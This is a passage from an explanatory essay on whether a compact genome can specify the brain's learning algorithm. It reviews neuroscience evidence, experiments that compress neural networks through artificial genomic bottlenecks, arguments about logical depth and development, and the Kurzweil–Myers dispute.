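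The proportions varied widely. One kind of neuron that sends signals out of the cortex made up 0.1% of excitatory neurons in some samples and 5% in others. Many of these differences changed gradually from the front of the brain to the back. A gradient takes little genetic information to specify, because one chemical signal that fades with distance can adjust a whole sheet of tissue. The main exception was the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. It adds substantially to the shared design, with several kinds of neuron found nowhere else and a ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons more than twice that of other areas.

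Similar cells could still run different algorithms, just as similar transistors do in different computers. Mriganka Sur's group addressed this point more directly by rerouting signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. A normal visual cortex contains an orderly map of orientation columns, small groups of neurons that each respond best to stimuli at a particular angle. Nielsen recounts in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that the rewired auditory cortex developed such columns and a recognisable map. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to lights flashed from different directions.

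Some defenders of specialised brain regions suggest that the intact visual areas might be responsible for sight in cases like this. That can't explain the map, which formed in the auditory cortex itself. But the map was messier than a normal one, so either the auditory tissue or its new connections were deficient in some way. The behavioural tests covered only the crudest aspects of sight, and Nielsen considers the result limited evidence. The experiment also exchanged one sensory area for another, which leaves open whether the areas used for language or planning are equally interchangeable.

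Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, that would only show that it uses one algorithm. The algorithm could still be several megabytes long, because the genome would need to encode it only once for the whole cortex to use it. Marblestone told Patel that nobody knows what the cortex computes. He suggested it might be a general prediction engine in which each area learns to predict any part of its input from any other part. He also thought the brain might use a rough version of backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, or something else.

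### Zador's case for inborn wiring

Zador divides the code differently. In his 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning*, he argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. He cites two related deer mouse species that dig burrows of different shapes. Pups raised by the other species still dig the burrow typical of their own.

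Zador's argument implies a larger L in the equation above. A learning algorithm in the everyday sense includes a rule for changing synapses and a starting structure for it to work on. The rule might take only a few lines of code. But if fast learning depends on the starting structure, the structure could take up most of the bits, and an engineer who copies only the rule will get a slow learner.

The deer mouse evidence fits both Zador's view and Byrnes's. Byrnes can assign burrowing to the Steering Subsystem and still hold that the cortex starts out with no knowledge. Most skills that animals have at birth also fit both views, because they show that the genome specifies behaviour without showing where in the brain it does so. An inborn cortical circuit that does something useful before any learning would count against Byrnes.

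The special neurons of the human visual cortex are weaker evidence for Zador's view. They suggest that evolution has adapted part of the cortex for vision, though that part may still have to learn to see. Marblestone accepts that something like this may matter. He told Patel about the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas for vision systems that need less training because they have built-in assumptions that surfaces form the boundaries of objects and can hide one another. A few such assumptions would need little genetic code, but hundreds of them, for language and social life as well as vision, would make the cortex's share of the code much larger than Byrnes expects.

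### Minsky's many mechanisms

Minsky doubted that there was a single algorithm to find, a view he developed in his "Society of Mind" theory. Nielsen's *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* quotes him as writing, "The trick is that there is no trick." He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures, many involved in different mental activities. Evolutionary psychologists add that some complex behaviours, such as music, dance and the use of pronouns, occur in every known culture.

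The atlases support Minsky's view that the brain has many different parts, but most of the variety they show is below the cortex. If people rely mainly on the cortex for science and engineering, that variety may have little to do with the abilities AI researchers most want to copy.

The specialised regions of an adult brain are also weak evidence of what the genome specifies, because learning can produce specialisation. The visual cortex might specialise in vision mainly because the nerves from the eyes lead there, as they do in nearly everyone. Universal behaviours have a similar explanation, since people everywhere share the same drives and grow up among other people. Critics reply that if the cortex were a general learner, healthy regions should take over the work of damaged ones. They sometimes do, but people with face blindness often never fully overcome it. So the cortex appears to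 be flexible within limits, and neither the pure general-learner theory nor the fixed-module theory predicts exactly where those limits fall.

### What rocket engineering requires

Byrnes's argument from novelty bears directly on how long the learning algorithm can be, which the cell counts and the ferret evidence can't settle. His examples include quantum mechanics and rocket engineering. None of our distant ancestors learned these subjects, so natural selection can't have supplied parts designed for them. The learning algorithm must therefore rely on very general regularities that these subjects share with the problems those ancestors faced, and Byrnes doesn't see how an algorithm that assumes so little could be very intricate.

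The early steps are hard to fault. Byrnes already accepts the possible objection that rocketry resembles toolmaking or tracking animals, and says that a resemblance this abstract is exactly what he means.

The last step is much weaker, because a general-purpose program isn't necessarily short. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run, handles programs its designers never imagined, yet the leading compilers run to millions of lines. A basic compiler for a simple language needs only a few thousand. Much of the extra code makes the compiled programs run faster, supports more kinds of machine and deals with awkward cases.

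Brains could be similar. A short program might eventually learn rocketry, but learning it from a few years of study might take thousands of extra tricks for memory, attention and noisy data. Those tricks would still pass Byrnes's test, because they would be useful in every subject. The genome-size argument is meant to show that a compact program can learn efficiently, so a program that only learns eventually would not be enough.

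General competence could also come from specialized parts used in new combinations. A rocket engineer imagines shapes in space, follows explanations and reads what earlier engineers wrote. Inborn abilities in spatial reasoning, language and imitation would help with all of this, even though none of them evolved for building rockets. Byrnes responds to arguments from culture by arguing that people invented language and science in the first place, which a collection of less capable things could not have done. This shows that human brains have some unusual ability, but it doesn't rule out special parts for language or for learning from others. People also learn some things much more easily than others. Nearly all children pick up speech without lessons, while long multiplication takes years of school, which is odd if the algorithm assumes only that patterns recur and things have parts.

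The novelty argument is still a good reason to doubt that the brain has a separate module for every skill. It makes a general core likely but does not establish its size.

### Rewards as the compact part

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have been looking for the brain's advantage in the wrong part of the learning system. He told Patel that such a system has an architecture, a learning rule, initial settings, and a loss or reward function, which scores how well the system is doing. AI researchers usually choose simple functions, such as one that scores how well a model predicts the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many complicated ones for different parts of the brain and switched them on at different ages, together acting as a curriculum.

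Patel noted that this could explain how such a small genome produces such a capable learner. He suggested that a reward function can be a single line of Python, so a thousand of them would take up little space, and Marblestone agreed. At 40 characters a line, a thousand lines come to 40 kilobytes.

The harder problem is how a short inherited rule can apply to things our ancestors never encountered. Marblestone's answer, which he takes from Byrnes, starts with a crude inborn detector. The superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain, responds to something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and the animal flinches. Part of the amygdala learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. This predictor receives signals from the cortex, which has learned rich concepts, so it soon responds to the word "spider" as well as to a real spider. The genome specifies the detector, the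 flinch and the instruction to predict the flinch, while the concept of a spider is learned.

The same method could attach shame to situations that no ancestor ever faced. Marblestone imagined the AI researcher Yann LeCun hearing him misdescribe one of LeCun's theories on the podcast. Evolution could have given Marblestone rough cues for status and disapproval, and his brain could have learned to connect them to this new situation. Flies do something comparable on a small scale in a part of their brain called the mushroom body, where dopamine signals train particular neurons to associate smells and other sensations with food or harm.

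However, a line of code is short only if the functions it calls already exist. A rule such as "flinch if an insect is approaching" needs something that can detect insects. Patel raised this problem, noting that the Steering Subsystem seems to need a whole visual system of its own. Marblestone agreed that it was complicated, and took this as another reason to expect much of the genome to go into wiring the Steering Subsystem. Reward functions take little genetic information to specify compared with a list of synapses, but with their detectors included they may well take more than the cortex's learning rule.

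Marblestone extends the idea to human evolution, though less confidently. He leans towards thinking that the mammalian cortex already had much of its potential, and that new social instincts made a larger cortex more useful to our ancestors. The new instincts and the larger cortex could both have taken few genes, which would fit the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees. Patel pointed out that primates gain neurons more efficiently than rodents do as their brains get heavier, so the cortex itself may have improved too, and Marblestone allowed that it might have.

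If Marblestone is right about rewards, engineers can't discard everything in S. A machine doesn't need a vomiting reflex or a fear of spiders, but it may learn far more slowly without whatever makes babies look at faces, follow another person's gaze and practise speech sounds. Byrnes points out that programmers can give a brain-like system any reward function, and that a system whose reward is always zero will act at random forever. Nobody knows which human drives a machine needs to learn as efficiently as a person, or how many bits those drives occupy. Engineers therefore have to find L, the relevant parts of M, and an unknown portion of the instincts that Byrnes and Marblestone consider the largest part of the code.

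## How a small genome can specify a large neural network

The brain's share of the genome, including what it specifies for both learning and instinct, is less than 100 megabytes, yet it has to produce a network with about 100 trillion connections. Several research groups have studied how this could work by encoding artificial neural networks in much smaller artificial genomes, then measuring how well the resulting networks perform before they have learned anything.

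### The worm and the cortex

Some animals have a genome large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which has 302 × 302 entries, or about 91,000. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, which can hold about 200 million bits. At one bit per entry, the table would fill less than 0.05% of the genome. Using 8 bits per entry to record the strength of each connection would still take less than 0.5%.

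The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human cortex alone has around 10 billion neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that listing the cortex's connections would take 10^15 bits or more. That is about 160,000 times the raw capacity of the genome, and between 1.5 and 2 million times the 60 to 85 megabytes that selection appears to protect. The estimate already leaves out pairs of neurons that aren't connected, which are the majority. This saves less space than one might expect, because each remaining connection has to be stored with an address.

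The worm's genome has room for a full list of its neural connections, but the wiring is regular enough that a shorter description would do. Kim and Kaiser (2014), in *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome*, compared a wiring map of 279 of the worm's neurons with versions scrambled by swapping the ends of connections. Each neuron kept its number of connections, and the fairest comparison is with scrambled maps that also kept the same share of connections within the worm's ganglia, its anatomical groups of neurons. The compression program gzip shrank the real map more than the scrambled ones. It also shrank a map of 998 regions of the human brain more than scrambled versions of that map, partly because the fibres leaving a region run in bundles to a few destinations. But the human map records only about 18,000 links between regions, so it doesn't show how far the wiring between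 single neurons would compress.

### A table of cell types

A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can make a grid of any size. A more useful kind of rule relies on cell types. Suppose a brain has 100 types of neuron, and its genome stores a table that gives, for every pair of types, the probability that a neuron of the first type connects to a neuron of the second. The table has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. At 8 bits each, they take up 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. As the network grows, each pair of neurons connects with the probability listed for their types. The table takes up 10 kilobytes whether the brain has a thousand neurons or ten billion.

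In a real brain, the probability of connection would, at a minimum, also have to fall with distance. Otherwise, a neuron in a ten-billion-cell cortex with even a 1% chance of connecting to each of the others would end up with 100 million synapses. A second table, giving the range of each kind of connection, adds another 10 kilobytes.

A 20-kilobyte table can replace a 10^15-bit list of connections because most of the missing bits come from chance. Two brains grown from the same table would share an overall pattern but differ at many individual synapses, and the genome doesn't have to specify those differences. Comparing the genome with a full list of connections therefore overstates how much it must specify. Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, model development with a table of this kind and argue that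 the randomness can be an advantage because it produces varied individuals.

The table does grow quickly with the number of types. The mouse atlases found about 5,000 clusters of cells, and a full table for 5,000 types would have 25 million entries. At 8 bits each that is 25 megabytes, roughly a third of everything selection appears to protect. Much of it would be blank, since many types never meet, and much of the rest could repeat. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, give an example with 10 cortical areas, 10 cell types in each and 100 neurons of each type per area. By their formulas, a table of all possible connections between single neurons takes 100 million bits, and a table by type and area takes 20,000. If every link between areas follows one of four standard patterns, 1,000 bits are enough. (The totals printed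 in the paper are higher than its formulas give.)

The main weakness of such tables is that they treat all neurons of a type as interchangeable. A table can connect smell neurons to fear neurons at some average rate, but it can't single out the neurons that respond to fox odour unless they are a separate type. Shuvaev and colleagues likewise doubt that repeated standard modules could encode a rat's inborn fear of fox odour or a spider's ability to build a web.

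Granier and colleagues describe two finer patterns of connection in the cortex. Excitatory neurons of one type tend to connect to others that respond to similar stimuli. In the mouse's visual cortex, neurons of one broad type that send signals to different areas rarely connect to each other locally. Learning could produce the first pattern without the table specifying it. The second seems to require splitting the type, and every split makes the table longer. If each neuron ended up with its own type, the table would again be the full list of connections.

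### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

Shuvaev and colleagues avoid this growth by replacing the table with a small neural network, here called the genomic network. This network serves as the artificial genome and computes the connections of a much larger task network. It can treat each neuron individually without storing a row for each one.

Their simplest task is to recognise handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST. The task network has 784 input neurons (one for each pixel of an image), 800 intermediate neurons and 10 outputs (one for each digit). It has 636,010 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights, which are the strengths of connections. The procedure runs as follows:

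1. Give every neuron in the task network a label of ten binary digits, loosely comparable to the presence or absence of ten molecules on a cell's surface. An input neuron's label encodes the row and column of its pixel, and an intermediate neuron's label is just a number from 1 to 800.
2. Start the task network with random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images, by backpropagation.
3. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights. Its input is the labels of two neurons, 20 digits in all, and its output is a single number, the weight of the connection between them.
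4. Run the genomic network on every pair of connected neurons, and overwrite the task network's weights with its outputs.
5. Go back to the brief training in step 2, starting from these new weights, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

*Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador, 2021) uses a Gray code to label pixels, so nearby neurons have labels that differ in only a few digits. This makes it easier to find rules that depend on position.

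The repetition is essential. Ordinary training might arrive at a solution that has no short description, and compressing it once at the end would ruin it. Here the genomic network is too small to memorise the weights, so each overwriting loses some detail, and the next bout of training has to start from what is left. Over many rounds the two networks settle on weights that do the task well and that a small network can also produce. Shuvaev and colleagues express the goal as finding the genome G that minimises

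J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where E₀ is the task network's error before any further learning, H is the size of the genome, and λ sets how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller one. In practice, they choose a size and then minimise the error.

Labels get longer very slowly as a network grows. Ten binary digits can distinguish about a thousand neurons, and 34 can distinguish ten billion. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the minimum size of a genomic network therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. This is an advantage over methods that store something for each neuron. A genomic network of the minimum size could output a weight for every pair of neurons in a brain, but those weights might not be useful.

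### Accuracy before any learning

The weights were very useful on the tasks tested. A genomic network with 1,973 adjustable numbers, 322 times fewer than the task network, produced a digit recogniser that classified 94% of new images correctly before any further training. Full training without compression reached 98%, and guessing would score 10%. The other tasks were CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs in ten categories, two video games (one of them *BeamRider*), and HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal must learn to run.

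| Task | Adjustable numbers in the task network | Compression | Performance before learning | Performance after full training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| *BeamRider* | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Close to the trained score | Baseline |
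| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | Baseline |

One control rules out a dull explanation. Networks often do better if their starting weights merely fall in a sensible range, so Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, keeping the values but not their places. Accuracy on digits fell to chance. The genomic network had evidently captured something about which neurons should connect strongly. (The shuffled network did still learn faster than an ordinary one, so the range of values is worth something too.)

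The compression ratios are harder to interpret, because a high ratio can mean either that the genomic network is an efficient code or only that the task network was much larger than necessary. The network for the photographs, a harder task than the digits, tolerated less compression, but the *BeamRider* network kept an excellent initial score even at about 3,500-fold compression.

### Gene-like rules and a random baseline

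Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, ran a comparison that helps to separate these explanations. Their artificial genome looks more like biology. Each neuron has a list X of how strongly it expresses each of G genes, and a G × G table O gives the effect of every pair of genes on a connection. The weights follow by matrix multiplication:

W = X O Xᵀ

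Two neurons therefore connect strongly if they express genes whose products are compatible. Training adjusts X and O directly and rebuilds the weights from them at every step.

This first version hardly compressed anything. For a simple digit recogniser with no intermediate neurons, the genome needed 90% as many numbers as the original network to match its 93% accuracy, because it had to store a list for every neuron. The team then laid the neurons out on a grid and made gene expression depend on position. Each gene's activity peaked at one point and faded with distance, so three numbers described it across the whole grid. The recogniser now passed 80% accuracy with less than 2% of the original numbers. A larger network, with 784 intermediate neurons, passed 80% with about 0.025% of its original numbers, a 4,000-fold compression.

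As a non-biological baseline, Barabási and colleagues also built weights by multiplying a fixed random matrix by a small trained one. The spatial genes outperformed this baseline in the simplest recogniser when both had few trainable parameters, but only matched it in the larger network. So most of the 4,000-fold saving probably reflects how little information it takes to recognise handwritten digits, and the same is likely true of much of the saving that Shuvaev and colleagues achieved on that task.

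*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a small artificial genome were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. The study did not compare this genome with other compact codes, so the benefit might come from imitating growth or from using any reasonable short description of the network.

These experiments are good evidence that useful inborn structure can be compressed a great deal, but weak evidence about how far the brain's can be. The tasks are far simpler than anything an animal does, and the ratios achieved so far would not be enough on their own. If all 75 or so megabytes of functional DNA were an artificial genome with one byte for each number, a 1,038-fold expansion would yield about 78 billion weights, less than a thousandth of the brain's 100 trillion connections. Repetition, chance or learning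 would have to supply the rest. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review that Zador co-wrote, lists extending the algorithms to larger networks and more complex designs among the work still to be done.

### Repeating a module

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a network can gain from repeating one module. In the harder of the paper's two memory tasks, a network reads a stream of ones and zeros and must tell whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every n from 2 up to a limit N. The researchers train a module of 20 to 80 neurons on the easiest case. They then freeze its internal connections and add a copy each time N goes up by one.

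The group had found in earlier work that the links between one module and the next can't simply be copied. If training sets them directly, two modules of 80 neurons need 6,400 weights between them, and the total rises in proportion to N. A genomic network with three layers of 16 neurons can generate these weights instead. It takes the positions of two neurons and the module number, and outputs the weight between them. Its size hardly changes as N grows. The networks it built solved tasks as hard as directly trained networks did, and those with small modules tolerated random damage to their weights better.

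The generated links were also much more regular. Two to six underlying patterns could reconstruct 90% of the variation in their weights across modules, compared with 21 to 26 for directly trained links. Hamidi and colleagues expected something like this, because a small network that computes a smooth function of the module number can't change its output much from one module to the next. The task also suits the method unusually well, because finding whether a longer string is odd or even means repeating the same operation. There was little saving with small modules, and some genomic networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

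A compact code can also be reused over time. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), connections depend on a growing network's age as well as its neurons' positions, so one code generates the wiring for every age. The method descends from HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network to compute the connections of a larger one. According to the paper, using a compact code to fill in a larger network "is not by itself a realistic model of neural development".

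### Whether a bottleneck helps networks generalise

Shuvaev and colleagues go further and suggest that a small genome is an advantage in itself, because it has room for only the most important parts of a solution, which should then be useful for new tasks. In machine learning, a constraint with this effect is called a regulariser. It discourages overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Mitchell and Cheney make a similar argument in *The Genomic Code* (2024), likening the genome to the compressed middle layer of certain AI models.

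In the first test, Shuvaev and colleagues used the genomic network trained on digits to initialise a network that had to recognise items of clothing in images of the same format. This network learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. The team attributes this to the digits, which may be too easy to recognise to require any general knowledge of images.

Results on photographs were better but still mixed. Copying the weights of a trained photograph recogniser cut the time needed to learn house numbers from about 20 epochs (complete passes through the training images) to one. Passing the weights through a genomic network with 92 times fewer numbers worked equally well, but no better. The genomic network did better than direct copying when the team transferred only the earliest of the nine layers. With just the first layer transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy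 in 3.2 epochs, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. Transferring just the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

On the photographs themselves, compressed networks started far ahead but then followed the same learning curve as networks that had started from scratch, so they were no better at learning. This matters more for the genome-size argument than the transfer results do, because the argument is about how efficiently the brain learns.

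The simulated cheetah provides the strongest evidence for the claim. With uncompressed networks, it often moved strangely, for example by tumbling or gliding along on its back. With compressed networks, it ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts. The others took much longer, apparently because they had to unlearn their strange movements. However, the experiment compressed a very small network by a factor of 4.9, and the learning curves come from four training runs. The compressed networks were also compared only with uncompressed ones, so some other mild constraint might have worked as well.

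Barabási and colleagues tested networks that had to learn new written characters from one example each. Tenfold compression raised accuracy slightly, from 89.5% to 90.5%, but 500-fold compression lowered it to 86.1% and 1,000-fold to 83.2%. The compressed networks avoided the overfitting that the uncompressed ones eventually showed. Still, severe compression seems to reduce accuracy, at least in this test, and the genome's compression is severe. The claim that compression helps learning may be true of some circuits, such as the early stages of vision, but the experiments don't support it as a general rule.

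### What it cost to find the small codes

Shuvaev and colleagues could train their digit recogniser with ordinary training in about 20 epochs. The bottleneck version took 500 rounds of a sixth of an epoch each, or about 83 epochs, plus training the genomic network in every round. For the photographs, each of the 500 rounds took 10 epochs, for a total of 5,000. The finished code has about 15,000 numbers, and its size does not indicate how much training was needed to produce it.

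The nine-layer photograph network was impossible to train when its weights came from a genomic network with random starting values. The team therefore let it keep most of its own weights in the early rounds and gradually phased in the generated ones.

Even so, the search had two advantages over evolution. Backpropagation calculates which way to adjust every number, whereas mutations are random. Each round also wrote what the task network had learned back into the genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. They think the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution, but random mutation would presumably need far more trials to reach the same result.

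Compression doesn't have to take this much computing time. Barabási and colleagues train their gene-like rules directly, which took an average of 97 seconds for their larger digit recogniser, compared with 89 for the uncompressed network. But they started with the right kind of code and a task that can be solved with very few numbers. The time a search takes depends on such advantages at least as much as on the length of the code it finds.

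### Compressing the learning rule

Most of these experiments compress the abilities a network has before training, and the researchers supplied the learning method, backpropagation, separately. In two other studies, researchers tried to compress the learning rule itself.

*Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) uses rules that change a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Earlier versions used up to four inherited numbers for each connection, so the genome was larger than the network. Wang and colleagues attach the numbers to neurons instead, which reduces 40,000 numbers to 800 for two layers of 100 neurons. An evolutionary search chose the numbers, and the network then started each new maze with random connections and had to learn its way around. In very challenging mazes, this network,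 with about 1,300 inherited numbers, beat a more conventional memory network with over 20,000. This result is closer to what is required to support the argument than any of the digit recognisers, although navigating a maze is much simpler than rocket engineering.

Granier and colleagues searched for backpropagation itself. Their genome consisted of three small tables that specified how two types of neuron connect within an area, forwards to the next area, and backwards from it. Each generation contained 32 small networks with different genomes, and the best genome survived. The search found a circuit that carries out a form of backpropagation. A larger network wired in the same way reached 96% accuracy on a simple classification task, which was as good as the standard method.

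Twelve table entries is a very short description of a powerful learning algorithm, but it leaves out the parts the search started with. Granier and colleagues had already designed the two neuron types and two kinds of connection so that they could implement backpropagation. They had also arranged the areas in a strict hierarchy and fixed the order in which signals passed through them. The search only had to find what connects to what. To repeat this for the cortex, researchers would need good models of its neurons and synapses, and a genome has to encode those parts as well as the table.

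## What it costs to grow a brain from the genome

In the computer experiments described above, a small genome became a network almost at once, whereas a human genome takes nine months to produce a newborn's brain. Critics object that the genome-size argument leaves out the work of development. Their objection depends on the difference between a program's length and its running time.

### Length and running time

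A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of instructions. With five internal states and two symbols, the table has ten entries. Each entry either stops the machine or makes it write a symbol, move one cell left or right and switch to a new state, which gives 21 options. There are therefore 21^10, or about 17 trillion, possible tables, and 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that, among the machines that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, the longest run takes 47,176,870 steps.

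With four states, a table takes 33 bits and the longest run is only 107 steps. With six, it takes 56 bits, and the longest known run has too many steps for anyone to write out the number in ordinary digits. No program can calculate the longest run for every size of table, so no general formula can turn a program's length into a limit on its running time.

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure for this, called logical depth. It is roughly the time that the shortest program for a thing takes to produce it. A slightly longer program is sometimes far faster, so the definition allows a few spare bits, s:

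D_s(x) = the smallest T(p) among programs p that produce x and have |p| ≤ K(x) + s

Here |p| is a program's length, T(p) is its running time, and K(x) is the description length of x. The earlier examples are both shallow, because a one-line program prints a million zeros quickly and the shortest program for a million coin tosses just copies out a stored record. A deep object has a short description, but every such description takes a long time to run. A slow program doesn't prove that its output is deep, because another short program might produce the same output quickly.

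A grown brain may well be deep, though nobody has proved it. Whether the learning algorithm is deep matters more to an engineer. If it is, the engineer must either run a slow program to get it or write a much longer one. If it is shallow, the engineer can skip the growth that an animal has to go through.

### Hiesinger's case for growth

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, thinks programmers may not be able to avoid growing a brain. His book *The Self-Assembling Brain* argues that AI researchers have copied the brain's ability to learn but left out the growth that comes before learning. In Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), a podcast interview about the book, he compares the genome to an apple seed. People know what the seed will become only because they have watched other seeds grow. Hiesinger doubts that anyone could work this out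 from the DNA alone, without comparing it with DNA whose results they already knew.

Hiesinger's mathematical example is Rule 110, which fills in rows of black and white squares. A square is black in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless the square and both its neighbours are all black. The rule fits in one byte, yet a colleague of the physicist Stephen Wolfram proved that, with a suitable first row, the pattern can carry out any computation a computer can. Hiesinger concludes that nobody can calculate the thousandth row without producing the rows before it, and he suspects that nobody can work out a brain from its genome without going through the steps of its growth.

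The proof implies only that no procedure can answer every question about how every starting row will eventually behave. It doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular row, or for one useful feature of it. Hiesinger himself calls Rule 110 far too simple to be a good model of brain development. When the interviewer suggested that nobody could infer the growth algorithm from DNA, even in principle, he said he didn't know.

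Hiesinger also describes growth as a source of information. This is true in the sense that writing out the thousandth row square by square takes many more bits than writing the rule. But the description length hardly rises, because the rule and the number 1,000 are enough to reproduce the row. In the same way, growth can turn a genome into a network that would take 10^15 bits to list, without lengthening the shortest program that produces it. Chance does add bits, because noise in gene activity and development prevents the genome from fixing the exact wiring, as De Domenico (2025) points out in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*. An engineer can probably replace most of that noise with a random number generator.

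Hiesinger's argument concerns depth and does not affect the limit on length. It would still matter a great deal if AI needed to grow, but he concedes that growth is wasted effort for a single task such as recognising faces. Researchers who evolve networks with simulated growth may have to run a few dozen artificial genes through several hundred rounds of regulation to produce one network to test, then repeat this over many generations. This takes vastly more computing than ordinary training, and by his account it had never produced better results.

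He thought growth might become worthwhile for general intelligence, because networks at the time tended to forget one task when trained on another. Large language models have weakened that argument, since a single network with a designed layout and no growth can now translate, write software and prove theorems. But these models still need far more text than a child does, so growth might still matter for sample efficiency, though there is little evidence either way.

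### How a fly wires its eye

Hiesinger's laboratory has worked out an unusually clear example of growth, in which thousands of nerve fibres in a fruit fly reach their correct positions. The fly's eye has about 800 units. Each contains eight light-sensitive cells, and six of them send fibres, called axons, to the first layer of the visual brain. Each of these six cells receives light from a different direction. The cells that receive light from the same point sit in six different units, and their axons have to end up together. About 4,800 axons therefore arrive in the wrong groups and have to rearrange into the right ones.

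One solution would be to give every axon and every target a matching molecular label, like a postal code. Hassan and Hiesinger (2015), in *Beyond Molecular Codes*, doubt that such a code could specify a complex circuit unambiguously. The fly seems to need much less:

1. Bundles of six axons grow into the brain in a wave. One sticky protein holds neighbouring bundles in place, and another preserves the arrangement within each bundle. In simulations by Kehribar, Wit and colleagues (2026), in *Selective adhesion preserves eye patterning as axonal retinotopy in the Drosophila brain*, the wave and the two adhesive forces were enough to reproduce the eye's layout in the brain.
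2. The growing tips anchor themselves where they arrived. Langen, Agi and colleagues (2015), in *The Developmental Rules of Neural Superposition in Drosophila*, filmed this in living pupae and called the anchored ends heels. The heels stay put and form a grid.
3. The front of each tip creeps away from its heel at an angle and speed that depend only on which of the six types of cell it belongs to. Two types keep extending for more than ten hours, and two hardly move.
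4. The fronts that belong together meet in the gaps between the heels and stop. The angles vary by about 10 degrees and the grid is slightly warped, so Langen and colleagues doubted that a timer alone could stop them accurately. They thought the fronts must respond to their surroundings.

Each step depends on the one before. If the bundles arrived out of order, the grid of heels would be irregular, and a fixed angle would no longer lead to the right place. The axons also steer one another. *Axonal self-sorting without target guidance in Drosophila visual map formation* (Agi, Reifenstein and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 30,000 thin projections on the growing tips form a shifting mesh that guides the axons. When the researchers destroyed all the target neurons, the pattern still formed, though it didn't last.

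The process also produces order that the fly doesn't seem to need. The six axon ends in a finished group always sit in the same sequence around its edge, although they carry the same signal to the same cells. Langen and colleagues explain the sequence as a side effect of the sorting rules. An engineer who copied the adult brain exactly would reproduce this sequence for no apparent benefit.

### Why the genome is hard to read

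The fly's genome contains no picture of this pattern. More generally, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney point out in *The Genomic Code* that a genome differs from a blueprint because its parts don't correspond to parts of the body it produces. "Program" is a better comparison, though it suggests explicit instructions that settle every detail. "Recipe" allows for chemistry and variation, but they consider it too vague to build a theory on.

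They prefer to compare the genome with a generative model, such as a neural network that is trained on pictures of horses and then produces new ones. Many such networks have an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which expands a list into a picture. Most of the numbers affect many features at once, so they don't stand for a single part such as a leg or a mane. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the list and the growing embryo is the decoder. DNA specifies only the sequences of molecules and how strongly those molecules stick to one another and to DNA. Together, these attractions determine which genes are active in which cells.

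If this is right, no single stretch of DNA is likely to hold the learning algorithm. The information that specifies it would be spread across genes that also do other things, and its meaning would depend on the state of the cell.

In the analogy, the short list is useless without the decoder, which is often far larger, so the size of the list greatly understates the information needed to produce a picture. An embryo, however, builds its decoder as it grows. Each new type of cell has new proteins and makes different parts of the DNA accessible, which changes how its descendants use the same genome. If the whole decoder comes from the genome, it adds no bits to those already counted in the genome.

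### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

A public quarrel that began with a talk by Kurzweil in August 2010 was about these questions, although neither side separated them. *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, Ganapati's article for *Wired*, reported Kurzweil's calculation that the genome holds about 800 million bytes, that removing repetition and compressing the rest leaves 50 million, and that half of that is for the brain. Kurzweil equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. Terrence Sejnowski, who leads a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

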